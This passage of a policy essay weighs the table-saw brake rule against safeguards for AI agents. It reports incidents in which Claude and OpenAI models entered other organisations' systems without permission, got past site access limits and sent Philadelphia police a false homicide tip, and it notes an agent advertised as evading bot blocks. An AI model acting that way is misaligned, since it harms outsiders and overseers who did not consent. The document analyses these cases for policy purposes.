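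Gass gave the Commission much lower figures than the rest of the industry did. In 2012 SawStop put the added materials and labour for its brake at about $58 per saw, although another firm's estimate was close, at $74. Gass also said that SawStop had spent about $700,000 on tooling for its first bench saw, while the Power Tool Institute expected each manufacturer to spend between $2 million and $10 million on redesign and retooling. SawStop had an obvious reason to estimate low, and the other manufacturers had an obvious reason to estimate high. A National Consumers League fact sheet gives an even lower added cost of $37 to $57 for a bench saw, but elsewhere it gives about $100. The Commission's range is a safer guide than these estimates.

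The brake is worth having throughout that range. It prevents about $2.60 of harm per dollar of cost at the high end and more than $9 at the low end.

The Commission put the net benefit of a rule covering all types of saw at $1.28 billion to $2.32 billion a year. By its own assumptions, this is too high. When staff worked out the total, they subtracted the costs from the full $3,503 for a bench saw, and from the equivalent full figures for the other types, as though the brake would prevent every injury. Applying the 90 percent gives about $1.11 billion to $2.07 billion:

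| Type of saw | Harm avoided per saw, at 90 percent | Cost per saw, low to high | Yearly sales under the rule, at low and high cost | Yearly net benefit, at low and high cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bench | $3,153 | $338 to $1,210 | 419,083 and 219,769 | $1,180 million and $427 million |
| Contractor | $5,175 | $531 to $1,376 | 69,902 and 55,115 | $325 million and $209 million |
| Cabinet | $11,579 | $576 to $1,276 | 51,187 and 46,242 | $563 million and $476 million |
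| All | | | | $2.07 billion and $1.11 billion |

The correction removes between 11 and 13 percent of the published benefit, which is not enough to change the conclusion. Nor does a weaker brake. At 70 percent effectiveness and the highest costs, the rule would still come out about $776 million a year ahead. (The Commission printed the parts of this sum as dollars per saw, such as $272.92 for a bench saw, but they match the yearly totals in millions.)

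In its comments on the 2017 proposal, the Power Tool Institute objected that replacement parts would cost about $36 a year, not the $11 the Commission had estimated. By 2023 the Commission had raised its estimate to $14. It conceded that the costs would exceed the benefits at $36, but that looks like another mistake. The remaining difference of $22 a year comes to less than $200 in present value over ten years. That would raise the highest cost for a bench saw to about $1,400, before any further loss of sales, and the brake would still prevent $3,153 of harm.

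The newer blade guards raise a more serious doubt. In the 2017 study, staff found that saws without the guards were about seven times as likely to injure someone as saws with them. If that is right, a new saw is already much safer than the average saw in use, and adding a brake would prevent far less harm. The Commission wrote that the net benefit would then not be "strongly negative" and might still be positive, which is a much weaker claim than a net benefit of a billion dollars a year.

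Gass and another commenter, David Pittle, doubted the sevenfold difference because injuries had not fallen as the new guards spread. The Commission doubted it too, noting that the study covered a single year, that staff could not identify the type of guard in about a fifth of the cases, and that more careful people might have bought the newer saws. These are good reasons to distrust the figure. But some of the difference may be real, in which case even the corrected net benefit is too high.

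### How much of the harm falls on other people

If the brake is worth so much more than it costs, the standard explanation for why buyers don't insist on it is externality, meaning harm that falls on someone other than the buyer and seller and so does not enter the price. The National Consumers League makes this point, writing that "consumers and society already pay billions per year" for injuries. An insurer may pay the surgeon and then charge everyone it insures slightly higher premiums. An employer has to rearrange shifts or train a replacement, and relatives take time off to help.

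These costs are too small to explain the outcome. The Commission estimated that pain and suffering made up 69 percent of the cost of injuries, and most of that falls on the person who was hurt. Medical bills, the part most likely to fall on an insurer, made up only 3 to 6 percent, depending on where the patient was treated. The rest was lost work, much of it the injured person's own earnings.

If bench saws follow the overall pattern, medical bills and lost work make up 31 percent of the $3,153, or about $980. Even if other people bore all of that, the user would still face about $2,180 of expected pain and suffering, well above the highest estimate of the brake's cost. A hobbyist who accepted the Commission's figures and cared about nobody else would therefore still want the brake.

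So either buyers misjudge the risk, or they put a lower value on pain and suffering than the Commission did. The Commission based its value on a statistical analysis of jury awards in product liability cases. People who win at trial are probably not typical of everyone who cuts a finger, and jurors who have just seen an injured person may put a higher value on pain and suffering than they would when shopping for a saw. The result depends heavily on this value. Without any pain and suffering, the brake would save about $980 per bench saw, which is between the low and high estimates of its cost. People agree that a lost finger costs more than the hospital bill and the missed work, but they disagree about how much more.

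Nobody really knows w. Sales figures cannot settle it, because almost no one has sold the brake on a cheap saw, so few buyers have had the choice that the calculation describes. The Commission estimated that the brake and its replacement parts would add between $311 and $769 to the cost of owning a bench saw, before any patent royalties. But SawStop's cheapest saw cost $900, while ordinary bench saws started at $139, and SawStop's saws were also high-end machines apart from the brake. Someone who refused to pay $761 more for a different class of saw might have paid $200 more for the same saw with a brake.

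### Rare risks and hidden quality

Even a sensible buyer may misjudge how dangerous a saw is. If amputations make up the same share of injuries on bench saws as on saws in general, about one bench saw in 2,000 causes an amputation each year. An owner could use the saw for a decade, know several others who do the same, and never hear of a case. Yet amputations account for more than half of the cost of injuries, so most of the brake's benefit comes from preventing an injury that buyers have hardly any experience of.

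The Commission also doubted that users could avoid the danger by taking care. Many woodworkers wrote to recommend common sense, and staff replied with accidents it does not prevent: the wood kicks back, something distracts the user, a glove catches, or a hand slips while clearing scraps from a blade that is still spinning down. Staff did not claim that buyers are unaware of such accidents. But a buyer who thinks accidents happen to careless people will expect a below-average risk and pay less for protection.

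Even buyers who judge the risk well need to know which products reduce it. In 1970 the economist George Akerlof used second-hand cars to explain what happens when sellers know the quality of their goods and buyers do not. Buyers who cannot tell a good car from a bad one offer a price between what the two are worth. Owners of good cars find this too low and keep them, so the average car on sale gets worse. Buyers then lower their offers, and more owners of the better cars decide not to sell.

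Suppose a defence against prompt injection costs a developer $10 a month per customer and is worth $30 a month to the customer. If customers cannot tell which AI agents have the defence, an agent sells for the same price with or without it. Developers then have a reason to drop it, because they save $10 a month per customer and lose no sales, even though customers would gladly have paid for it.

Hidden quality explains much more about agents than about saws, where it explains very little because SawStop can fire the brake with a hot dog in front of the customer. A business can learn what an agent is capable of by trying it for a week, but that week is unlikely to include an attack. The business also can't easily look up how the agent would fare in one, since few developers publish their own safety test results. Staufer and colleagues found no information about testing by outsiders for 23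 of the 30 agents in the Index.

Akerlof recognised that guarantees, brand names and licences can repair some of the damage, and the market for agents has equivalents. Most of the 30 developers documented compliance with a recognised standard, such as SOC 2, which concerns how a company handles customers' data. For the business platforms, Staufer and colleagues found that such standards largely took the place of tests on the agent itself. HubSpot, for example, had an outside firm try to break into Breeze, but published neither the method nor the results. The wholesaler can learn something about the company's security from a compliance certificate, but not whether the agent would obey a fraudulent invoice.

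### Purchasers who are not the users, and rivals who undercut

The calculation for a hobbyist assumes that the buyer's own fingers are at risk. But Josh Ward's school chose the saw that injured him, and it would have had to pay for a brake to protect someone else. A buyer in that position has no reason to count even the user's pain and suffering, unless the buyer cares about the users or expects them to sue. Externalities therefore do more to explain why saws lack brakes in schools and workshops than in home garages. The Commission had no power over industrial workplaces, where the buyer and the user are also often different people.

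With most business software, the people who choose it are not the only ones it affects. The wholesaler's managers choose the invoice agent, but the clerks work with it, and suppliers and customers who had no say in the choice depend on it. If the agent pays a fraudster, the wholesaler loses the money, so it has good reason to want a safeguard. But if the agent sends one customer's prices to another, the first customer bears the loss and may never find out.

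Competition makes it harder for a company to act alone. Adding $193 to the price of a $139 saw more than doubles it, while competing saws still sell for $139. If every maker had to add a brake, none would lose customers to a cheaper rival, although some people would buy no saw at all. Large toolmakers would also gain little from being first with a brake, even if it succeeded. The Commission estimated that table saws brought in less than one percent of revenue at five of the biggest.

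AI companies compete on speed more than on price. An agent that stops to ask for approval takes longer to finish a task, and a developer that delays a release for more testing may lose customers to one that does not. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI each slowed or paused some training and releases after incidents with their models, and adds, "But neither is stopping." The companies had also signed a joint letter called Pacing the Frontier.

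One would expect a joint letter if each company were willing to slow down but afraid to do it alone. But both companies slowed some of their work without a law requiring it. Competition had weakened their incentive to be careful but had not removed it.

### When an agent harms a stranger

Unlike a saw, which can injure only someone within reach of it, an agent with internet access can affect people who have never heard of the company that runs it. These people pay nothing for the agent, so their safety adds nothing to w, and they can claim compensation only if they discover what happened and who was responsible.

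Several organisations were in this position in 2026. In July, Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that runs a platform for open-source AI. This prompted Anthropic to check its own records, where it found three incidents in which Claude models had gained access to other organisations' systems without permission. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a fourth, which happened in January but was found only in August, after Anthropic's first search had missed it. Anthropic said it had notified everyone affected.

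Something similar happened at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Claude's actions affected real people and organisations in nine of the institute's 43 test runs.

On 9 October Anthropic published a further report on less serious cases, *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). In some, Claude had used the websites of US federal, state and local government agencies in ways Anthropic did not intend, and in others it had reached organisations' data despite a fee or an access restriction. Anthropic described the real-world impact as minimal. It notified each agency and briefed the White House.

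One of the affected websites collects tips for the Philadelphia police about unsolved murders. In July, Claude sent it a false tip about a real case. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reported that the police didn't know about this until Anthropic told them in October, more than eleven weeks later. They searched the site's records and found the tip had been marked as spam and never forwarded to them. "Unsolved cases involve real victims, grieving families and investigators working to secure answers," the department said in a statement.

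In this case the harm to outsiders was probably small, perhaps some staff time and an unpleasant surprise. But it fell on the police department, which had bought nothing from Anthropic and agreed to nothing. If a detective had spent a week on the tip, the department would have paid for that too, and without Anthropic's message it would not have known whom to ask for reimbursement.

These incidents show who can get hurt, but they are poor evidence of how often it happens. They all took place during tests or the companies' internal use, not during use by customers. In the cybersecurity tests, Anthropic or the institute had turned off safeguards that normally come with the released models. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts for further cases and reported none as serious as the four it already knew of. That is reassuring, though a company checking its own records may overlook things,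 as Anthropic did in its first search.

Anthropic's response counts against the simplest version of the argument. Southern (2026) reported in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* that the company had cut off live web access in its internal evaluations. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), access was to stay off until Anthropic had confirmed that its monitoring would "reliably catch behaviors like these". No customer had paid for this precaution and no court had ordered it. It presumably made some tests slower or less realistic, which Anthropic accepted to protect strangers.

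A company may do this because its staff care about the harm, or because it wants to keep the trust of customers and governments. The simple condition includes neither motive, though one could count reputation as part of w. But Anthropic acted only after finding the incidents, and the restriction covered its own evaluations, not the agents that other businesses run on its models. Harm also affects a company's reputation only when somebody notices it. The Philadelphia police had not noticed it, and they called the delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable".

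### A safeguard that mostly benefits websites

If safeguards go unadopted because they mostly benefit people other than the customer, features that protect third parties should be rarer than features that protect the customer. Signed web requests are a good test, because almost all of the benefit goes to other people's websites.

Whenever an agent opens a page or submits a form, it sends the website a request. The request usually carries a label naming the software that sent it, but the sender can put anything in the label. With a signed request, the developer attaches a digital signature made with a secret key and publishes a matching public key. The website uses the public key to check that the signature is genuine. Only someone with the secret key could have made it, so a genuine signature identifies the agent. Any developer may use this method, which is an open standard called HTTP Message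 Signatures.

If a website can identify an agent, its operator can decide how to treat that agent. A shop could let the agent buy things but limit how often it checks prices. A police force could hold back a tip from an agent until a person confirms it. A signature also makes the developer much easier to hold responsible, because the operator knows which company to contact if something goes wrong, though it does not make the agent behave well.

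Of the 30 agents that Staufer and colleagues examined at the end of 2025, only ChatGPT Agent signed its requests. Seven published a stable label and the network addresses they used, which gives websites a weaker way to identify them. Six used labels like those of an ordinary Chrome browser, so websites would tend to mistake them for human visitors. Browser Use's developer advertised that the agent could get past systems that block bots.

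The developer has little to gain from signing and may lose by it. A website that recognises an agent can block it or charge it for access, and the customer will then blame the agent for failing at its task. Amazon, for instance, threatened legal action because Perplexity's Comet did not identify itself as an agent when it used Amazon's site. Perplexity argues that an assistant acting for a user is much like a human assistant and should be able to go wherever the user can. A company in Perplexity's position has little reason to hurry to add signatures.

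Only one agent in 30 uses signatures, as the externality argument predicts, but there are other explanations. A signature is useful only if websites check it, and websites have little reason to check while hardly any agents sign. Developers and websites may each be waiting for the other, which would limit adoption of even a feature that benefited both. Comparison with other safeguards also gives the externality argument only mixed support. A way to stop the agent mainly helps the customer, and 20 of the 30 agents had one. But sandboxing and defences against prompt injection help the customer too, and only nine agents documented sandboxing and seven documented defences against prompt injection. Customers cannot easily see whether those defences work, so hidden quality, rather than an externality, may be limiting their adoption.

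## The case for leaving the choice to buyers

Anyone in the United States who wants a table saw with a brake can buy one. Opponents of a federal rule believe this means the market is working. People who value the brake pay for it, and everyone else knows the blade is dangerous and chooses to save the money. On this view, low sales reflect what buyers want, and a regulator who overrides their choice leaves most of them worse off.

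### Whether buyers understand the risk

Mohorovic (2017), one of the two commissioners who voted against the 2017 proposal, gives the fullest version of this argument in *Statement of Commissioner Joseph P. Mohorovic on the Commission’s Proposed Mandatory Rule*. He accepted that table saws cause horrific injuries and that the brake greatly reduces them. But the Commission may act only against an "unreasonable" risk, and Congress did not define that word. In a 1978 case about swimming-pool slides, a federal appeals court wrote that people who have accurate information about a risk and still accept it may well be judging reasonably.

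Mohorovic applied a test devised by David Pittle, one of the agency's first commissioners. A risk is reasonable under this test if buyers know that it exists, how likely an injury is and how bad it could be, and have learned how to deal with it. They must also have no safer way to get the same benefit at the same price, and be unwilling to pay more for less danger. Mohorovic thought table saws met every condition. The blade is an obvious hazard, woodworkers often discuss kickback, and most buyers had passed over the two brands that then offered AIM.

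The argument is weakest on how likely an injury is. Mohorovic wrote that any reasonable consumer knows that touching the blade means getting hurt. That is true, but a buyer also needs to know how often people touch it. Adler replied that knowing a saw can cut you is about as useful as knowing a plane can crash, and cited a 1980 decision by the same court about lawnmowers. The judges said people might reasonably accept the risk of a sharp knife, since a blunt one is useless, but they saw no evidence that mower owners understood the danger from the blade. A saw with a brake still cuts wood, so the mower seems the closer comparison. According to Adler, Pittle also disputed Mohorovic's use of the test, and had spent four and a half years on a UL committee pushing for the brake.

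Mohorovic also argued that freedom has to include "the freedom to make a 'wrong' choice". He compared an overprotective agency to the robots in the film *I, Robot*, which imprison people for their own safety, and asked why the Commission would stop at requiring a brake when banning table saws would prevent more injuries. The law provides a fairly good answer, because it requires a rule's benefits to bear a reasonable relationship to its costs, and a ban would take away the saw's usefulness as well as its danger.

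Most people who wrote to the Consumer Product Safety Commission agreed with Mohorovic. About 92 percent of the 1,600 comments on the 2011 notice opposed a mandatory rule, and only about 66 of the 437 comments on the 2017 proposal supported one. People who write to an agency about saws are hardly typical buyers, so these counts don't measure what buyers in general think, and what the commenters wrote is more useful. The Commission reported that most of the woodworkers who defended consumer choice wanted saws with the brake to be available, and that some owned one. They objected to the government making the decision for everybody.

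Peter Feldman cast the only vote against the 2023 proposal. His dissent, attached to the Consumer Product Safety Commission's minutes, was about patents and an unfinished proposal. He did not appeal to consumer choice until the proposal's withdrawal in 2025.

### What a rule would cost buyers

The Commission agreed with its critics that a rule would make saws much more expensive. It expected the cheapest bench saws to more than double in price, to $400 or more, and total sales to fall by 17 to 50 percent. Its estimates for each type of saw show that buyers of cheap saws would be hit hardest:

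| Type of saw | Retail price without a rule | Expected price rise | Expected fall in sales |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bench | $139 to $1,399 | $285 to $700 | 19 to 57 percent |
| Contractor | $599 to $1,999 | $450 to $1,000 | 12 to 30 percent |
| Cabinet | $1,399 to $4,999 | $450 to $1,000 | 7 to 16 percent |

The Power Tool Institute's *Facts About CPSC's Proposed Table Saw Rule* gives a much larger price increase for bench saws, $900 to $1,000. SawStop's job-site saw costs roughly that much more than professional saws from other makers, but the saws differ in more than the brake. In 2012 the Institute estimated an increase of $100 to $800. According to prices in ENR, a construction magazine, SawStop's cheapest saw costs $300 to $770 more than bench saws from brands such as DeWalt and Milwaukee, which is close to the Commission's range.

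The best argument against making everyone pay is that people who rarely use their saws may face less risk. Several commenters wanted the Commission to count injuries per cut instead of per saw, but it answered that it had no data on cuts. Adler supported the rule but thought the risk from a table saw depended on hours of use, which supports the commenters' view. Adler compared this to two neighbours who live beside a minefield. Each crossing is equally dangerous, so the neighbour who crosses every day is more likely to step on a mine.

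The Commission estimates that the brake prevents about $3,153 of harm over the life of an average bench saw and costs the owner between $311 and $769. If risk is proportional to use, someone who saws a tenth as much as the average owner avoids only about $315 of harm, and could sensibly refuse the brake at almost any price in that range. Someone who saws a quarter as much should want it even at the highest price. A rule requiring the brake would make both buy it. However, occasional users may be less practised, which would make each cut riskier.

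The SBA Office of Advocacy (2024), which represents small firms within the federal government, added that the Commission's analysis of small firms had left out the higher costs to the many small businesses that buy table saws. It also asked the Commission to consider exempting portable saws, because small manufacturers had told the office that most accidents happen on larger saws in professional settings.

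The evidence for exempting portable bench saws is poor. In the Commission's 2017 study, they were involved in about 61 percent of injuries, so the exemption would leave most injuries outside the rule. The Power Tool Institute cites a survey from 2007 and 2008 that put their share at 10.5 percent, but Commission staff later doubted that survey's data. The Institute also extrapolates from 25 injuries reported to its members over six years to only 74 for all 5.35 million bench saws. But a manufacturer learns of an accident only if someone reports it, so hospital records are a much better guide.

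### False alarms, riskier tools and carelessness

Opponents also argued that the brake creates problems. According to the Power Tool Institute, damp pressure-treated wood, static electricity and voltage spikes can set it off by mistake. Each activation costs the owner $155 to $210 for a new blade and cartridge, and the Institute claims that the average saw has more than one activation a year. The Commission used SawStop's estimate of one every nine years, based on sales of replacement cartridges.

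If the brake activated more than once a year, as the Institute claimed, the owner of a bench saw would spend at least $1,300 on activations over ten years, in present value, which is more than the brake costs. But the Institute had earlier told the Commission that replacement parts would cost about $36 a year, which at its own prices is enough for one activation every four to six years. The true rate may well be higher than SawStop's estimate, especially for builders who cut damp timber outdoors, but more than one activation a year is hard to believe.

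Some commenters expected owners to get tired of false activations and bypass the brake. The Commission replied that most would have little reason to, because the brake does not interfere with normal use. That is probably true of a hobbyist cutting dry boards in a garage, but less true of the builder. Miller and Yarborough (2017), in *Public Interest Comment on The Consumer Product Safety Commission’s Proposed Rule*, pointed out that the blade guard has the same weakness, because users can disable it too.

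Miller and Yarborough, of a university centre that studies regulation, also warned that the lightest saws would at least double in weight. This is plausible, since the lightest bench saws weigh 34 pounds and SawStop's smallest weighs 68, though the saws differ in other ways. The Commission accepted that some saws would become heavier and less portable, but it did not put a price on the inconvenience. A contractor who carries a saw upstairs every morning would notice the extra weight each time and might never need the brake.

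More worryingly, people who can't afford the new saws may do something more dangerous. Mohorovic mentioned online instructions for building a table saw out of a hand-held circular saw, which has neither a guard nor a stable base. The Power Tool Institute says accidents from this kind of misuse fell in the 1980s, when cheap bench saws spread. The Commission conceded that riskier substitutes would reduce the benefits of a rule, but replied that the rule would pay for itself even if the brake were only 70 percent effective.

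That reply doesn't really answer the objection, because the people in question would not have the brake. The Commission's figures allow a more direct check. At its highest cost estimate, about 297,000 people a year would give up buying a bench saw, and the net benefit on the bench saws still sold would be about $427 million, assuming the brake is 90 percent effective. Riskier substitutes would cancel that benefit if they caused an average of about $1,440 (41 percent) more harm per person than an ordinary bench saw. An upside-down circular saw could easily be that much worse, but some people would lower the average by hiring a professional or giving up the project. At the lowest cost estimate, far fewer people would give up buying a saw, and the substitutes would have to be more than four times as dangerous as a bench saw to cancel the benefit.

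Richard Trumka, a commissioner who voted for the 2023 proposal, said in a statement attached to the same minutes as Feldman's that he had given up a table saw after too many close calls. He had replaced it with a miter saw, a router table and a circular saw with homemade jigs. He told this story to show how dangerous table saws are, but it also shows that people do change tools, and that a careful person can do so for safety.

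Finally, a saw with a brake might make its user careless, an effect researchers call risk compensation. The Power Tool Institute calculates from SawStop's data that SawStop users are nearly five times as likely to touch the blade as users of ordinary saws, and blames a false sense of security. The Commission replied that a spinning blade frightens people even when a serious injury is unlikely, and that nobody wants even a small cut, but it admitted that it could not predict how users would behave.

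The fivefold figure probably exaggerates the effect. When a SawStop brake fires, the owner has to buy a new cartridge, so the company has a good chance of learning about even a tiny nick, while someone who nicks a finger on an ordinary saw may tell nobody. Even if the figure is right, five times as many contacts with a tenth of the harm each would halve the total harm from the blade. The objection is stronger for injuries the brake does not address, such as eye damage from flying splinters, which is more likely when a user stops using the guard.

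### One saw with a brake from every maker

The SBA Office of Advocacy had earlier suggested a compromise. Its *Advocacy Comments on Safety Standard Addressing Blade-Contact Injuries on Table Saws* (2017) predicted that the rule would drive most or all small manufacturers out of the market and asked for alternatives. According to the Commission, the office proposed letting each manufacturer keep selling ordinary saws as long as it also sold a model with AIM. In the version the Commission considered, a company that made both bench saws and contractor saws would have to offer at least one of each with AIM.

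The Commission answered that this compromise would address only some of the injuries and might be harder to enforce. A manufacturer could technically comply by offering one overpriced model that few shops stocked. The compromise would also help small firms less than the office hoped, because each would still need a licence or its own technology, and redesigning even one model would cost roughly $100,000 to $700,000.

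But the compromise has an advantage that the Commission did not discuss. Buyers could choose between two saws from the same maker, perhaps identical apart from the brake. Their choices would show how much they are willing to pay for the brake, which SawStop's sales cannot show.

### When safeguards get in an agent's way

An approval step interrupts every action it covers, unlike the brake on a saw, which does nothing during an ordinary cut. The burden it places on customers therefore depends heavily on how they use the agent.

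Suppose the wholesaler's agent makes 400 payments a day and a clerk needs 30 seconds to check each one. Checking them all takes three hours and 20 minutes a day, which is a large part of the work the agent was supposed to save. If one fraudulent invoice arrives each month, the clerk will see about 8,000 requests for every one that should be refused. After correctly approving thousands of requests, the clerk will probably stop reading closely. This approval fatigue means that asking for approval more often can make each approval less reliable.

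Suppose instead that the agent asks for approval only before it pays a new bank account, which happens 20 times a day. Those checks take ten minutes, and the clerk is much more likely to catch the fraudulent invoice because it is one of 400 requests a month instead of one of 8,000. A rule that required approval for every payment could therefore make the wholesaler slower and less safe than it would be with a setting it chose itself.

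Prompt injection filters can raise false alarms, much as wet wood can trigger the brake. If a filter wrongly holds back 1 percent of the wholesaler's genuine invoices, it stops four a day, or about 80 for each real fraud. At $15 of staff time each, these false alarms cost $1,200 a month. That is worth paying if the filter prevents a $20,000 loss. But if the wholesaler has already capped payments at $2,000, the filter can save at most $2,000 on that invoice, and it may miss some attacks. Safeguards overlap, so the value of each depends on which others are in place, and the customer usually knows more about that than a regulator does.

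User behaviour gives this argument some support. In Anthropic's figures for Claude Code, full automatic approval was about twice as common among very experienced users as among new ones. A defender of consumer choice would say the experienced users had learned that most approval requests were a waste of time.

Experienced users who turn approvals off may also have learned the wrong lesson. If one session in 2,000 ended in a serious loss, more than two-thirds of people with 750 sessions would never have had one, and they would naturally feel that the approvals had been unnecessary. The usage figures fit either explanation, since they measure how often people turn approvals off, not whether they are right to do so. The case for leaving the choice to customers is also weaker when the agent's mistake would hurt somebody else.

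### What businesses say they want

If customers value safeguards, developers have a commercial reason to supply them, and large companies say they do value them. Caylent, a cloud services company, commissioned a survey of 200 senior leaders at American and Canadian organisations with at least 1,000 employees. Millares (2026), in *Enterprise AI Agent Adoption Hinges on Guardrails, Caylent Finds*, reported that 98 percent would let agents make changes to live business systems on their own with the right safeguards in place. When asked what would speed up adoption, 83 percent rated guardrails at least as important as the model's intelligence.

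Caylent's business depends on companies adopting such systems, so it had a reason to want these answers. Almost anyone will also agree that an agent should have the right safeguards, but the respondents did not have to say how much they would pay for them or how much delay they would accept. Similarly, a woodworker may say that finger-saving technology is a good idea and still buy the $139 saw.

The companies' actions are more informative. In the same survey, 59.5 percent said they already ran agents autonomously in production. That figure alone doesn't show whether they had bought the safeguards they wanted or gone ahead without them. The EMA survey of similarly large organisations gives some reason to doubt that they had bought them, since only a third of respondents said new agents received no more access than they needed. The two surveys reached different people, so the comparison is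 rough, but it suggests that companies do less about safeguards than their stated concern implies.

Still, developers have added protections without a rule like the one proposed for saws, such as the default approval steps in Claude and Codex. Caylent's chief technology officer, Randall Hunt, described the commercial reason, which is that people who can approve an agent's actions quickly, with guardrails to limit the damage, will be able to move faster. A safeguard that lets a customer trust an agent with more valuable work can pay for itself. A saw's brake can't pay for itself in this way, because the saw cuts the same wood without it.

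Adler's example from the car industry suggests that demand for safety can take a long time to appear. In 1956 Ford promoted seat belts and padded dashboards, and the campaign failed. Decades later, Volvo and Subaru used safety as a selling point, though Adler thought its appeal was still limited. The government had been setting safety standards for cars since the 1960s, so by then they were not selling in an unregulated market.

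### Telling a preference from a mistake

Both sides accept that most buyers decline the brake, but they disagree about whether buyers do so because it costs more than it is worth to them or because they misjudge the risk. Miller and Yarborough inferred the first reason from more than a decade of SawStop sales, writing that many consumers "have clearly not felt that the improvement in safety outweighed the cost". But those sales don't distinguish between the two reasons, because buyers who badly underestimated the risk would also decline the brake.

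Miller and Yarborough also suggested judging a safety feature by what its seller will guarantee. If SawStop trusted its brake as much as the Commission did, it could guarantee buyers against injury, and the price of the guarantee would reflect the remaining risk. During licensing talks, SawStop refused to cover other manufacturers against lawsuits, which they took as a sign that the brake was worth less than the Commission believed. The refusal is weak evidence of that, because SawStop would have been responsible for saws that other companies designed and built. A guarantee on its own saws would be a fairer test. An AI developer could similarly promise to repay customers for losses from prompt injection.

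An experiment with shoppers would be more direct. A retailer could offer the same saw with and without a brake, at a known difference in price, and ask shoppers how likely they thought an injury was. It could then tell a randomly chosen half that about 56 in 1,000 bench saws injure someone over ten years. If the informed shoppers bought the brake much more often, many of the uninformed ones must have been misjudging the risk. If the informed shoppers understood the figure and still chose the cheaper saw, Mohorovic's explanation would look much more plausible. The retailer would also need to ask how often each person expected to use the saw, since an occasional user has good reason to ignore the average risk.

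AI developers could run this kind of experiment more cheaply, because they can change a setting without building a new product. A developer could simulate an attack on each customer's own agent, show the result to a random half of customers, and compare how many in each group had the safeguard switched on a month later. It could also test whether approval steps still work after months of use by mixing harmless but obviously wrong requests in with the real ones, with the customer's consent, and counting how many people approve them.

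## Patents and the fear of a monopoly

SawStop's patents have limited which companies could sell saws with a brake, and so limited buyers' choices. A patent lets its owner stop others from making, using or selling an invention, generally for 20 years from the date of the application. Opponents of the federal rule feared that requiring a brake on every saw while SawStop held the patents would give the company a monopoly.

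### Who refused to license the brake

Saw makers and SawStop each accuse the other of refusing a deal, and both seem to be right about different years.

Gass first tried to license the brake to toolmakers. According to Hackaday (2017), an engineering news site, Ryobi came close to signing in 2002. It would have paid 3 percent of the wholesale price of every saw with the brake, rising to 8 percent if the industry adopted the system. On a saw with a wholesale price of $200, that is $6, or $16 at the higher rate. Ryobi kept stalling, and no toolmaker ever took a licence. Woodworking Network reports that most of them thought the brake too expensive and feared being held liable if it failed.

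Once SawStop was selling its own saws, it became the one refusing licences. *Companies Allege SawStop Refused to License Safety Tech* (Stuart, 2024) includes extracts from letters that Grizzly, a maker of woodworking machines, had given the Consumer Product Safety Commission. In July 2011 Gass told Grizzly that SawStop had to protect its business and its investors, and that if Grizzly was serious about a licence it should press the Commission for a rule. In September he said SawStop would earn less from Grizzly's royalties than from selling the same number of saws itself. He said that if the Commission required the brake, SawStop would offer "non-discriminatory licenses to all manufacturers". When Grizzly's chief executive tried again in August 2023, SawStop's chief executive, Matt Howard, replied, "I don't see a licensing agreement in our near future."

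Grizzly chose which letters to publish, but Gass's reasoning makes commercial sense. Suppose SawStop earns $250 on each saw it sells and would get an $80 royalty on each Grizzly saw with a brake. SawStop would then gain from a licence only if Grizzly sold more than three such saws for every customer it took from SawStop. Under a mandate, royalties would come from hundreds of thousands of saws a year, mostly sold to people who would never have bought a SawStop. The company therefore had good reason to grant licences only under a mandate.

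SawStop's German owner, TTS, took a similar position. In a letter to Howard and Gass, Feldman (2023) quoted a 2019 email in which the head of TTS's North American business declined to "craft a workable license structure" until doing so no longer looked like "a futile exercise". Feldman took this as a sign that TTS would exploit a monopoly, but TTS may just have been unwilling to negotiate over a rule that seemed to have no chance of being adopted. Either way, the Commission had to propose the rule without knowing what a licence would cost.

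Gass also sought a mandate in California, giving more than $40,000 to state legislators' campaigns for a bill that failed. By 2019 he claimed that he no longer owned any of SawStop or its patents, in a comment reproduced in *Saw stop ( USA )*, a thread on a British woodworking forum. If so, he no longer had a financial motive to seek a mandate, but the company's new owner still did.

### The cases against Bosch and Felder

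Bosch tried to compete without a licence. In July 2015 SawStop filed a complaint with the US International Trade Commission, which can block imports that infringe American patents. The commission's *Certain Table Saws Incorporating Active Injury Mitigation Technology and Components Thereof* (2019) records the case. SawStop relied on six patents and later dropped two. In September 2016 a judge at the commission found that Bosch's REAXX saw infringed two of the remaining four but not the other two.

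On 27 January 2017 the trade commission banned imports of the infringing saws and parts and ordered Bosch's American subsidiary to stop selling them. The import ban was to last until the patents expired, unless SawStop granted a licence, and it exempted saws imported for the federal government's own use. The commission had to consider the public interest before acting, and it found no reason there to withhold the orders.

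Three months later, the Consumer Product Safety Commission voted to propose that every new table saw have such a system. Another federal agency had just removed the only rival bench saw, Bosch's REAXX, that manufacturers could have used to argue they had a choice. Bosch and SawStop settled in August 2018 on secret terms, but the REAXX did not return, and Bosch said in 2020 that it had no plans to bring it back.

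The second case concerned Felder, whose system senses a hand before it touches the blade. In May 2024 SawStop sued Felder in federal court in Oregon. SawStop's *Complaint for Patent Infringement* (2024) named Felder's kappa 550, a large sliding saw, among the products at issue. Patsnap's *SawStop vs. Felder KG* reports that the companies settled after 78 days and that the court dismissed the case with prejudice, so SawStop cannot bring the same claims again. No court decided whether Felder had infringed SawStop's patents.

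### One patent out of more than a hundred

SawStop made its main concession in February 2024, before the Felder suit, when it promised to give up US patent 9,724,840 on the day a rule requiring AIM on all table saws took effect. Occupational Health & Safety's *SawStop to Dedicate Patent to Public Amid Proposed Safety Rule* (2024) quotes Howard as saying that opponents had identified this patent as their "key obstacle". Hackaday's *Tech in Plain Sight Table Saw Safety* (2024) calls the patent very broad and gives its expiry date as 2033. A Commission rule issued at the end of 2024 would have taken effect around the end of 2027, so SawStop was offering to give up roughly six years of protection.

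The offer was substantial, but manufacturers would have had to design and test their saws before the patent was free to use, and in the United States even building a prototype can infringe. This was probably only an inconvenience, since most table saws come from Taiwan and China, where an American patent does not apply.

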